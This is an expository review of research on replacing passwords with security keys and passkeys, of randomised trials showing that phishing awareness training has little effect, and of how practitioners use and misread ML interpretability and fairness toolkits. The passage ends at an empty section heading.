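In 2012, *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, by Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, tried to explain why passwords had survived. It listed 25 benefits that an ideal login method would provide: eight for usability (such as having nothing to carry), six for deployability (such as working with existing websites) and 11 for security (such as resisting phishing). It then rated passwords and 35 proposed replacements on each.

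Most of the 35 replacements were more secure than passwords, but all were harder to deploy. Passwords cost almost nothing per user, work in any browser, and are easy to reset. The comparison somewhat favoured passwords, since Bonneau and colleagues defined four of the six benefits used to judge deployability by what passwords already achieved. They argued that this was realistic, because any new method has to compete with the one everybody already uses.

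A website's operator could turn the ratings into a score, S = Σ Wⱼbⱼ, where bⱼ is a method's rating from 0 to 1 on benefit j and Wⱼ is the weight the operator gives that benefit. If only phishing resistance and negligible cost are counted, passwords are rated 0 and 1, and SecurID, a device that shows a new code every minute, is rated 1 and 0. A bank that gives phishing resistance a weight of 3 and cost a weight of 1 would score SecurID at 3 and passwords at 1. A recipe site with the opposite weights would score SecurID at 1 and passwords at 3, so it would keep passwords.

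Bonneau and colleagues suggested no weights of their own, but they noticed that websites competing for users were reluctant to make logging in harder, so less convenient methods spread mainly where people had no choice, as with employers and governments. The paper won a Test of Time award in May 2026. According to Gardner (2026), many later proposals included self-ratings based on its list of benefits, and cost, compatibility and people's dislike of carrying extra hardware are still the main obstacles.

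### How a security key detects a fake site

Bonneau and colleagues gave SecurID a perfect score for phishing resistance because they counted only attackers who collect codes and use them later, after the codes have expired. An attacker who uses a code immediately can still get in.

Suppose Alice's bank is at bank.example, and an attacker lures her to a copy at bamk.example. She types her password, and the attacker enters it at the real bank, which texts her a code. She types the code into the fake site, and the attacker passes that on too. The bank has received the right password and the right code, so it lets him in.

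A security key prevents this by making the login depend on the site's address. *Security Keys* describes the system that Lang, Czeskis and colleagues built at Google. When Alice registers her security key with the bank, it generates a new key pair for the bank's address and gives the bank the public key.

1. Alice types her password. The bank sends her browser a random challenge and a "handle" that identifies her key pair.
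2. The browser passes both to the security key, along with the address of the site it is connected to. Neither Alice nor the site can alter that address.
3. The security key checks that the handle belongs to this address. If not, it refuses to continue.
4. Alice touches the key, which signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The bank checks the signature with her public key and lets her in.

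If Alice is at bamk.example, the browser reports that address to the key and the key does not sign, whether or not Alice notices the misspelling. The attacker could persuade her to register her key with his site, but the bank would reject the resulting signatures because they would come from a different key pair and cover the wrong address.

Each site gets its own public key, so two sites can't compare keys to find out that they share a customer, and a thief who steals a site's database can't use it to log in. In Google's version, the device encrypts each private key and gives it to the website to store as part of the handle, so one device can work with any number of sites without running out of memory.

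Browsers could already identify people by key pairs, using certificates much like those of websites. But to create a certificate, users typically had to choose a type of encryption and a key length. Lang and colleagues wanted security keys to be "brainless" for users and easy for programmers to add to a website, so their design required neither group to make such choices.

A security key can't protect a computer that an attacker already controls. Malicious software can wait until Alice has logged in and then steal the cookie, a small file that keeps her logged in.

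### Google's employees

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, who had previously used one-time codes. Lang and colleagues analysed two years of the deployment and found that about 3% of logins with codes failed, compared with none of those with security keys. If 50,000 people each logged in with a code once a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 1,500 failed logins a day.

Logging in also became much faster. Lang and colleagues suggest that keeping a tiny key in the laptop helped. Employees also no longer had to click on the right box before entering a code and then submit the form. Not having to copy digits was not the main reason, since most of their codes had come from a similar USB device that typed the code for them. Among Google's ordinary users, security keys were faster than codes from a text message or an app.

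Employees with security keys needed less technical support throughout the period, and Google's support staff estimated that the keys saved thousands of hours a year. The company spent more on hardware because it bought about two keys per employee, but it judged the cost worthwhile.

The designers of the keys ran this evaluation, and they relied on records and unsolicited praise without interviewing anyone. The login times came from two days of data, which over-represent people who log in often and have had the most practice. Lang and colleagues also could not count the attacks that the keys had prevented. But the savings in time and support are believable, and they gave Google a reason to adopt the keys regardless of how many attacks the keys stopped. Google could also require its employees to use the keys, which a website can't easily require of its customers.

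### Login challenges against real attacks

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured protection more directly. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for a second proof of identity. The researchers examined more than 350,000 of these challenges, issued to three kinds of attacker: automated programs trying stolen passwords, phishers, and people targeting particular victims. The table shows the share of challenges the attackers failed.

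| Challenge | Automated | Phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State where you last logged in | 100% | 10% | too few cases |
| State the account's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Enter a code from a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Enter a code from an app | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
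| Use a security key | 100% | 100% | too few cases |

Phishers can ask their victims for a phone number as easily as for a password, so those questions stopped few of them. Prompts on a phone did better than texted codes, probably because they show the login's location and type of device, so the victim may notice that the login isn't hers.

The 100% for security keys rests on few cases. The margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, which implies only about a dozen cases, and just two targeted attacks involved a security key. Security keys won't sign for the wrong web address, which is a better reason to trust them. The 96% for texted codes comes from thousands of attacks in early 2018, but Doerfler and colleagues warn that attackers' abilities change. A phisher whose software passes codes on automatically would succeed more often.

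The researchers also studied 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users. About half of these users failed to log in at first, but 97% got into their accounts within a short time, roughly the same as with passwords alone. Among people who had chosen two-factor authentication, users passed 67% of security-key challenges and 82% of texted-code challenges. Among those who tried to answer, the figures were 100% and 98%. Security keys hardly ever failed when people used them, but people gave up or switched to another method more often than with texted codes, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them.

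These challenges protect people who have never changed a setting. Google picks the strongest challenge that the account's owner should be able to pass, and only people with suspicious logins see one. Together with the rest of Google's checks, the challenges blocked 92% of the phishing attacks. A security key offers better protection, but in 2018 few people had bought one and set it up.

### Setting up a key and fearing to lose it

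In *A Qualitative Study on Usability and Acceptability of Yubico Security Key* (Das, Russo and colleagues, 2017), 21 students from an introductory security course thought aloud as they tried to add a security key to their Gmail accounts. A coin toss decided whether each student followed instructions from Google or from Yubico, the key's manufacturer. Yubico's instructions led to a realistic demonstration of registration, and none of the students who tried it realised that it was only a demonstration and that they still had to register the key.

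The researchers sent Yubico their recommendations, and the company adopted some of them. When 35 more students tried the new version, they had much less trouble, but they were no more eager to keep using the key. They still needed their passwords, they saw little benefit, and they worried more about locking themselves out than about someone else getting in. In slides presented the next year, *Two Factor Authentication Usable Or Not*, Das (2018) therefore recommended explaining the benefits and risks as well as fixing the instructions.

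In Whitten and Tygar's terms, people could now do the task but were not comfortable enough to continue. These students knew more about computers than most people, so others would probably have found setup harder.

Two studies by Reynolds and colleagues tested setup and daily use separately. In the first, 31 people tried to add a YubiKey, another of Yubico's security keys, to Google, Facebook and Windows 10. Seamons reports in *Yubikey Usability Study* that most succeeded with Google, which guided them through the steps, but fewer than half did with Facebook or Windows. In the second, 25 people used a YubiKey for a month and generally liked it. Setup happens only once, but people who fail at it never find out how easy the key is to use.

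All these keys supplemented a password, but in FIDO2, a later standard, a key can replace it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group with more than 250 member companies, developed the standard with the World Wide Web Consortium. One part, WebAuthn, specifies how a website requests a signature from the browser, and the other specifies how the browser communicates with the device holding the private key. That device can be a security key or a chip inside a phone or laptop, and it can require a PIN or fingerprint before signing.

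In *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?*, Ghorbani Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues tested whether people would accept logging in with a security key alone. They randomly assigned 94 people to use either a key or a password on two imitation websites. The key scored 82 on the System Usability Scale, compared with 72 for the password. On a separate acceptance scale from 1 to 5, the key scored 4.3, compared with 3.4 for the password. Of the 46 people who used the key, 44 praised not having to remember anything.

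Eighteen of the 46 disliked having to carry the key. Participants also feared, reasonably, that whoever found a lost key could get into their accounts, because the key in this study worked without a PIN. Users had no quick way to cancel a lost key everywhere. Some participants wondered how they would log in on a public computer or let someone they trusted use their account.

The test conditions favoured the key, because participants had watched about five minutes of video on what it was and how to set it up, and they used it for one session on sites where they had nothing to lose. But their complaints closely match the framework of Bonneau and colleagues. The study's researchers judged that a FIDO2 security key lacked only four of the framework's 25 benefits, and three of those were having nothing to carry, recovering easily from loss, and resisting theft.

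*You still use the password after all* (2020) followed employees of a small company who used FIDO2 keys at work for four weeks. They too feared locking themselves out. Those whose browsers filled in their passwords automatically said the key was slower. Many people no longer type their passwords, so a new login method that compares well with typing may not be an improvement for them.

### Passkeys copy the key to other devices

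In May 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft announced that they would let people use FIDO logins on all their devices without registering each one. A passkey works like a FIDO2 security key, but a phone, computer or password manager stores the private key and can copy it to the owner's other devices through an online account. To log in with a passkey on a phone, the owner unlocks the phone with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

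This removes several of the problems the studies found. Alice already carries her phone, a thief can't use it without unlocking it, and if she loses it she can restore her passkeys on a new one. The website or phone can offer to create a passkey when she next logs in, so she doesn't need to buy anything or follow a manufacturer's instructions.

Syncing makes passkeys somewhat less secure than a security key, whose private keys can't leave the device except in a form that only the device can decrypt. Someone who takes over the account that syncs Alice's passkeys may be able to copy them all, depending on what else her provider requires before restoring them. Her bank therefore relies on the recovery procedures of a company it didn't choose. NIST's 2025 guidelines accept synced keys for most purposes, but not at the highest assurance level, which requires a private key that can't leave its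 device.

Synced passkeys are probably a good trade for most people. Phishing is common and cheap, and a synced passkey still won't work on a fake site. An attacker who wants to steal synced passkeys has to break into one account at a time, usually at a company with strong defences. People targeted by a government have more reason to keep using a security key.

Research had some influence on these designs. Lang and colleagues rated their own system with the 2012 framework. Frank Stajano, one of that framework's four creators, had designed a login device called Pico in 2011. It used a separate key pair for each account, and Gardner writes that it anticipated passkeys. But Google could deploy its design because it also made a browser, ran popular websites and employed tens of thousands of people. Syncing depended on the companies that make phones and operating systems. Syncing solved the problem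 of lost keys, which researchers had documented, but these companies would have heard about it from their own customers too.

### Getting back in, and keeping others out

Syncing doesn't help people who lose access to the account that stores their passkeys, so websites still need another way to let them in. Doerfler and colleagues found that such fallbacks often fail. About 7% of attempts to recover a Google account with a printed backup code succeeded, though the sample was small. A code sent to a backup email address worked 22% of the time.

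Fallbacks also give attackers a way around the passkey. If Alice's bank still accepts her password and a texted code, a fake site can display a message that passkeys aren't working and prompt her for the password and code instead. Google's challenge system dealt with a similar problem by not offering a weaker challenge to someone who had failed a stronger one. As a result, some legitimate users stayed locked out until they got back to a familiar device or network.

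People who use several companies' products can have trouble too. If Alice saves a passkey in Apple's password manager, it won't automatically appear on her Windows computer, although she can usually log in there by scanning a code with her phone. If she wants to change password managers, she can't read her passkeys off the screen and retype them, so both managers have to support a common way of transferring them. The FIDO Alliance published a draft standard for this in 2024.

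Passkeys have also given users the new task of removing any that an intruder has added. An intruder who gets into Alice's account once can add a passkey that keeps working until someone removes it. Fame Systems describes a study in which 31 people tried to recover from this kind of attack on Google, LinkedIn and PayPal accounts. About half considered themselves highly skilled with technology. Many either failed to remove the intruder's passkey or deleted every passkey, including the owner's, and they often needed help from the researchers.

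The services' emails warning that someone had added a passkey confused many participants. Several refused to click the links in case the emails were phishing, so following standard security advice kept them from using a genuine warning. The simulation can't show how often such attacks happen, but it suggests that services should label passkeys clearly so that people can tell which ones are theirs.

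### Offered, stored and used

By late 2026, many large websites offered passkeys, including Google, PayPal, Amazon and eBay, and Britain's Report Fraud service recommended them to the public. But a website that offers passkeys may have few customers who have created one, and those customers may still log in another way.

The best recent figures on these later steps come from Dashlane, which sells a password manager, and cover only its users. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that 57% of these users had stored at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier. They logged in with passkeys 2.5 million times a month, nearly twice as often as the year before. But passkeys still accounted for a minority of logins on major sites.

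| Site | Share of logins using a passkey |
|---|---|
| Google | 28% |
| PayPal | 18% |
| Amazon | 17% |
| eBay | 8% |

These users may not be typical. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, which would make the figures too high for the general public. But their passwords already fill in automatically, so a passkey adds less convenience for them, which would make the figures too low.

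Passwords are also common at work. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals, run by Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products. Of the respondents, 87% were familiar with passkeys, yet the most common way to log in at work was a username and password, at 43%. Employers had issued passwords to 52% of respondents when they started the job. Yubico and Okta argue that people keep using whatever login they receive on their first day, and want employers to give new staff phishing-resistant logins instead.

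Dashlane similarly recommends that websites make passkeys the default, begin removing passwords and texted codes, and set a date after which passkeys are required. Dashlane would benefit if they did, but the advice fits the earlier evidence. Google's employees switched because their employer decided to, while the students who could choose saw little reason to keep using their keys. Few consumer services have set a deadline, but LY Corporation has set one of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users. Yahoo Japan will have to help customers who lose their passkeys without giving phishers a way to take over accounts through the same process.

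## Security awareness training against technical defaults, 2007 to 2026

A passkey won't work on a fake website, even if its owner is fooled. Most employers also try to teach their staff not to be fooled. The best-studied method is embedded training, in which an organisation sends its employees simulated phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Many organisations also require a general security course once a year.

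### The early case for training

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed embedded training in 2007. They reasoned that people learn by doing, and that a lesson is most effective right after a mistake. Their laboratory results are summarised in 2009 slides from the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory, which Cranor had founded at Carnegie Mellon. People who received embedded training made better decisions than people who were only sent security notices, and a week later they still remembered what they had learned. They were no more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing.

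The results seemed to hold outside the laboratory. In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008) tested the system on employees of a Portuguese company, who did significantly better two days after the lesson and kept that improvement after seven days. In *School of Phish*, Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009) followed 515 people and found that they retained the knowledge after 28 days and that a second lesson helped further.

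The method also took little of people's time, since software could send the emails and only those who clicked had to take a lesson. Cranor, who co-founded Wombat, worked on these studies. Phishing training is now a multi-billion-dollar industry, with suppliers such as Proofpoint.

### Trials with a control group

In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate the early results at an organisation in Washington. They sent 1,359 employees three simulated phishing emails over seven months in 2011. Employees who clicked saw different versions of a lesson if they were in one of four training groups, and only a notice that they had clicked on a phishing email if they were in the control group.

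The share of employees who clicked fell from 60% in the first round to 32% in the second because the first email, about a change to the recipient's timecard, was more convincing, which a pilot test had not predicted. Among people who clicked in the first round, 34% of those who saw a lesson clicked again, compared with 36% of those who saw only the notice. Without this control group, the organisation might have concluded that the lessons had nearly halved its risk.

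Few people seem to have read the lessons. In the third round, the typical employee had the lesson page open for about half a minute, but the researchers estimated that reading it all took more than a minute. Some people closed it immediately because they thought it was part of the attack.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a much larger trial at a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half served as a control group. The training group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the control group. The training group also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password.

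The researchers suspected that the training page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

A sequel, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found a better result for training. In the study, 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Those who received training did better afterwards than a control group. But a message that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked at least as well, so the benefit seems to have come from the reminder rather than the lesson. Neither mandatory training for the most susceptible employees nor rewards for reporting phishing helped significantly. Training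 delivered a day later worked as well as training delivered immediately, which is evidence against the idea that people learn especially well right after a mistake.

Some of these results could also differ because training acts as a reminder whose effect fades. *School of Phish* found a benefit after 28 days and the 2024 trial found one within six weeks, but Caputo's emails were about three months apart, so any effect may have faded between them. But the trials differed in many other ways, and fading would not explain why training made people worse in the 15-month trial.

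### Eight months at a hospital system

The largest randomised trial took place at UC San Diego Health. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed simulated emails sent to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds in 2023. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary "404" error page. The other groups saw one of four lessons, based on Proofpoint's material:

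- a page of general tips;
- a set of questions about an example phishing email;
- a page of tips that marked the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for;
- a set of questions about that same email.

The trial used ten lures, the stories used in the fake emails. The table shows how many of every 1,000 recipients clicked on each one, with a simple average for the four training groups.

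| Lure | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 16 | 19 |
| Problem with login account | 34 | 11 |
| Benefits enrolment | 90 | 68 |
| Shared document | 96 | 68 |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 99 | 91 |
| Document to sign | 111 | 100 |
| Building evacuation plan | 117 | 86 |
| Traffic ticket | 204 | 183 |
| New dress code | 300 | 271 |
| New vacation policy | 310 | 308 |

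Averaged over the ten lures, an email sent to 1,000 people would get just under 138 clicks in the control group and just over 120 in the training groups. Training therefore prevents about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails, or 1.7 percentage points. This effect is statistically significant, but an attacker may need only one click. If they send an average lure to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the click rate. That is about 95% for the control group and 92% for the training groups.

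The choice of lure mattered far more than training. Across all groups, 1.8% of people clicked on the Outlook email and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. That is a difference of about 290 clicks per 1,000 people, roughly 17 times as many as training prevented.

Embedded training had a small effect partly because it only reaches people who click, typically about a tenth of employees in a given month. Yet by the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the last.

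People who did click paid little attention to the lessons. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. They completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue from repeated training does not explain the low rate.

Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course, which focused heavily on phishing. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year ago. The course was compulsory, so there was no comparison group that hadn't taken it, and it may have had some lasting effect on everyone. But earlier studies had found that what people learn in such courses fades within months, so if this one had taught employees to spot phishing, those who had just taken it should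 have done better.

### Why the early studies looked better

Many early studies compared people's click rates before and after training, which is unreliable because click rates differ greatly between lures. If a company sends the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December, its click rate will fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody has learned anything. Ho and colleagues note that the Portuguese study had no true control group to rule this out.

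Laboratory volunteers also gave lessons far more attention than busy employees do. Participants in Steve Sheng and colleagues' test of an anti-phishing game spent 15 minutes on training.

Other studies measured what people knew instead of what they did. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training of all kinds. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. It improved behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect may have been zero. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field had become extremely good at changing the precursors of behaviour, but not behaviour itself.

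Many of the employees Caputo's team interviewed already knew how to recognise a suspicious email, but had clicked because they were busy or the subject interested them. Similarly, clearer text in Chrome's certificate warning improved survey answers but hardly changed what people did.

### What can be said for training

The best evidence for training in the hospital trial comes from people who completed an interactive lesson. Their odds of clicking on later phishing emails were 19% lower than those of people who were given an interactive lesson but didn't finish it. If everyone's odds fell by that much, the average phishing email would get about 100 clicks per 1,000 recipients instead of 120.

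However, people chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that this should also have made people who finished a static lesson look better, and it did not. This argument is only partly convincing, because finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, whereas finishing a static one meant pressing a button at the bottom of the page. People who finished interactive lessons may therefore have been more diligent than those who finished static ones. A fairer comparison is between the groups that the hospital randomly assigned. Those offered interactive lessons clicked about 120 times per 1,000, and those offered static ones about 121.

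A newer trial, reported in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), required people to finish their training. It covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until after the trial. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email, though the control group was small, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Again the difficulty of the lure mattered more. 7% of people clicked on lures that were easy to spot, and 15% clicked on hard ones.

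Some lessons may work better than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a lesson still appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explicitly encouraged reporting largely eliminated the increase. Each lesson went with a different email, and everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so these designs should be tested in a randomised trial.

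Employees can also protect one another by reporting phishing, even if many of them click. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button to report suspicious emails. They estimated that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then delete the remaining copies. Employees kept reporting throughout the trial, and software sorted the reports so well that staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. These results are a good reason to install a reporting button and tell people about it. They are weaker support for phishing lessons, which did not increase reporting in the financial company's trial.

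### Measures that ask less of people

In the 15-month trial, a random two-thirds of employees also saw warnings above the simulated emails. Employees without warnings clicked on about 101 emails per 1,000. A one-sentence warning that the email looked suspicious cut this to 36, and a longer one that listed the reasons cut it to 33, which was not significantly better. The one-sentence warning prevented nearly four times as many clicks per 1,000 as the hospital's lessons did, though the two workforces and sets of emails were different.

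The warnings would probably be less effective in ordinary use. The company put them only on its simulated phishing emails, so they were never false alarms. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, and employees might learn to ignore its warnings.

Other measures work even if the person notices nothing, including security keys, passkeys, and password managers that refuse to fill in a password at the wrong web address. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would probably get more from spending on these than on training. But these measures don't stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment or paying a fake invoice, so some attacks will still depend on a person's judgment. Training people for those attacks can create problems too. The company in the 15-month trial planned to simulate a fraudulent message from its chief executive, but cancelled the exercise after it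 caused confusion.

Technical protections also have to stay enabled. Zou, Roundy and colleagues surveyed 902 Americans about 30 recommended practices for *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection Practices* (2020). Respondents were least likely to adopt tools that needed repeated attention, such as two-factor authentication and password managers. They more often adopted tools that ran automatically after setup and simple rules that required no tool.

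The rules may be popular partly because people overrate their own behaviour. In the survey, 94.6% of respondents said they always avoided links from unknown senders, the highest figure for any practice. Yet more than half of the hospital's employees clicked a simulated phishing link within eight months. The survey respondents and hospital employees were different groups, and many of the hospital's simulated emails looked like messages from the employer, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the self-reports.

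However, people had given up two automatic tools, automatic updates (13.3%) and antivirus software (11.0%), more often than any other security practice. Some had turned off updates because they wanted to decide what to install and when, or because an update had broken something.

### Why training is still compulsory

Many organisations have to train their staff in security whether or not the training works. American health privacy law requires healthcare organisations to provide security awareness training, and Rozema and Davis list European data protection law and the payment card industry's security standard among the rules that encourage or require similar training. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run simulated phishing campaigns every month. Ho and colleagues also cite insurers' guidelines as a reason for training.

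Training suits these rules because checking that 95% of employees finished a course is much easier than checking whether they would recognise a fake invoice. Early research also supported training, and by the time the large trials appeared, regulators had written it into their standards and companies had built businesses on it. Anyone who cancelled it might also be blamed for the next break-in, as with password expiry.

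These requirements even limited the research. The financial company could spare only a small control group because it had to train most of its staff that year. To comply, it gave the control group the same training when the trial ended.

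## How practitioners use interpretability and fairness tools, 2019 to 2026

People who build machine-learning models (programs that learn from past examples to make predictions) often want help checking them, unlike the employees in the phishing trials, who had not asked for training. Researchers and large companies have released free software for checking models, including interpretability tools, which show what influenced a model's predictions, and fairness toolkits, which show whether a model works worse for some groups of people than for others.

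*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) observed that interpretability tools had multiplied while little was known about how they affected practitioners (the data scientists, engineers and managers who build the models). Studies of practitioners have since found that some tools do not suit their work, some practitioners misread the results, and some companies do not act on results that their staff understand.

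### What the tools produce

Suppose a bank's model predicts a 70% chance that an average applicant will repay a loan, but only 30% for Alice, who has large debts and once missed a payment. An interpretability tool draws a chart that divides the 40-point drop between her debts and the missed payment.

SHAP, a popular tool, estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing winnings fairly among players. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's prediction when the facts are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. For example, a model might predict 50% when given only Alice's debts and 60% when given only the missed payment.

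- The debts lower the prediction by 20 points if SHAP adds them first (70 to 50) and by 30 if it adds them second (60 to 30). The average is 25.
- The missed payment lowers it by 10 points if it comes first (70 to 60) and by 20 if it comes second (50 to 30). The average is 15.

The chart therefore shows one bar of 25 points and another of 15. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to check, so the tools approximate.

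Many tools also rank the inputs for the model as a whole by averaging the size of these bars over everyone in the data. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings makeshift. For example, a past bankruptcy might lower the prediction by 50 points for the 1% of applicants who have one and barely change it for anyone else. Its average effect would then be about one point at most, so it would rank below an input that moves every prediction by two points.

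A fairness toolkit produces tables like the invented example below. In it, a bank has tested its model on past borrowers from two groups, half of whom repaid their loans.

| Error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses people who repaid | 10% | 30% |
| Approves people who did not repay | 30% | 10% |
| All errors | 20% | 20% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it rejects three times as many reliable borrowers in group B. Although the toolkit can calculate every row, someone at the bank has to decide which one matters.

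### Tools that did not fit the work

Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, compared what companies needed with what researchers offered. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners.

Most of the interviewees' teams looked to the training data first, whereas most fairness research took that data as given and looked for ways to correct the model. Collecting more data was the most common approach, used by 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. But teams had little help deciding what to collect. One engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students and did not know how to find them without paying people to score every essay.

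Most methods for measuring fairness require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many teams did not have this information. For example, companies that make software for American schools are typically not allowed to collect it. A team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

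Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had already received bad publicity, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most practitioners. Indifference is therefore an unlikely explanation for the obstacles the interviewees described.

In later studies, researchers watched people use the toolkits. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues had 11 practitioners think aloud as they worked and surveyed 56 more. Some participants changed their problem to fit the toolkit. For example, if a toolkit handles only yes-or-no decisions, a practitioner might turn a credit score into one, which would hide any unfairness in the scores themselves. Participants also copied the toolkits' example code, much as Android programmers had copied from Stack Overflow. Ten of the 11 wanted a toolkit that fitted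 into their existing workflow.

In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) asked whether the toolkits were fit for commercial use and found several gaps. Thirunahari's slides on the paper list compatibility problems, weak integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make decisions in a simulated scenario, and developed criteria for evaluating toolkits.

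Better engineering could fix many of these faults, but the tools would still need ongoing maintenance, because a toolkit that works with a company's software today may stop working with it after an update. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness projects on GitHub and found that some were much better maintained than others.

### Charts that people misread

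Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find mistakes. They took American census data from 1994, planted four faults in it, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one fault, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitated the common practice of filling in missing values with the average, and it made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

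Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data with either SHAP or InterpretML. They answered a question about each fault. They also said whether the model would work on current data and how to improve it using 20 of its wrong predictions. The right answer to the last question was that 20 examples were too few.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
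| Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Model trained on old data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed only one of the four planted faults, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did far better on the two broader questions, but an experienced data scientist could answer those without a chart. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 seemed to raise a person's income and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download.

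Nobody attempted the task without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding faults. It does show that having a chart was not enough to ensure that people found them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners about the same data and models. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts represented, and about half did not understand them at all. About two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy.

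The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the respondents charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but did not differ significantly from the others in how ready they thought it was for use. Practitioners with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

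How well people read the charts also depended on the tool. SHAP explains a complicated model after someone has built it. InterpretML can build a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so a chart can show each input's effect exactly. People randomly assigned to InterpretML read the charts more accurately and found the task less demanding than those assigned to SHAP. On this data, the InterpretML model was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the model that SHAP explained, so the easier charts did not require a less accurate model.

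People also used fairness toolkits uncritically. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. The ten who had no practical experience with fairness methods then took a tutorial on one of two popular toolkits, Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, and did a second, similar task.

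After the tutorial, the newcomers began to discuss whether the model's predictions might be unfair and how to correct them, which had not come naturally to them before. But 12 of the 30 practitioners, including six of the ten newcomers and two of the 11 most experienced participants, applied every measure in the toolkit without considering what it meant. They accepted the model if the numbers reached an often arbitrary threshold. Someone working this way with the loan table might stop after seeing 20% for both groups in the last row.

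The toolkits did not visibly affect whether people considered other harms, such as whether a hospital should use a model for this purpose at all. Even the improvement among newcomers may not be due to the toolkits, because nobody did the second task without a tutorial. At least one participant credited the interviewer's questions more than the toolkit.

### Results that nobody had to act on

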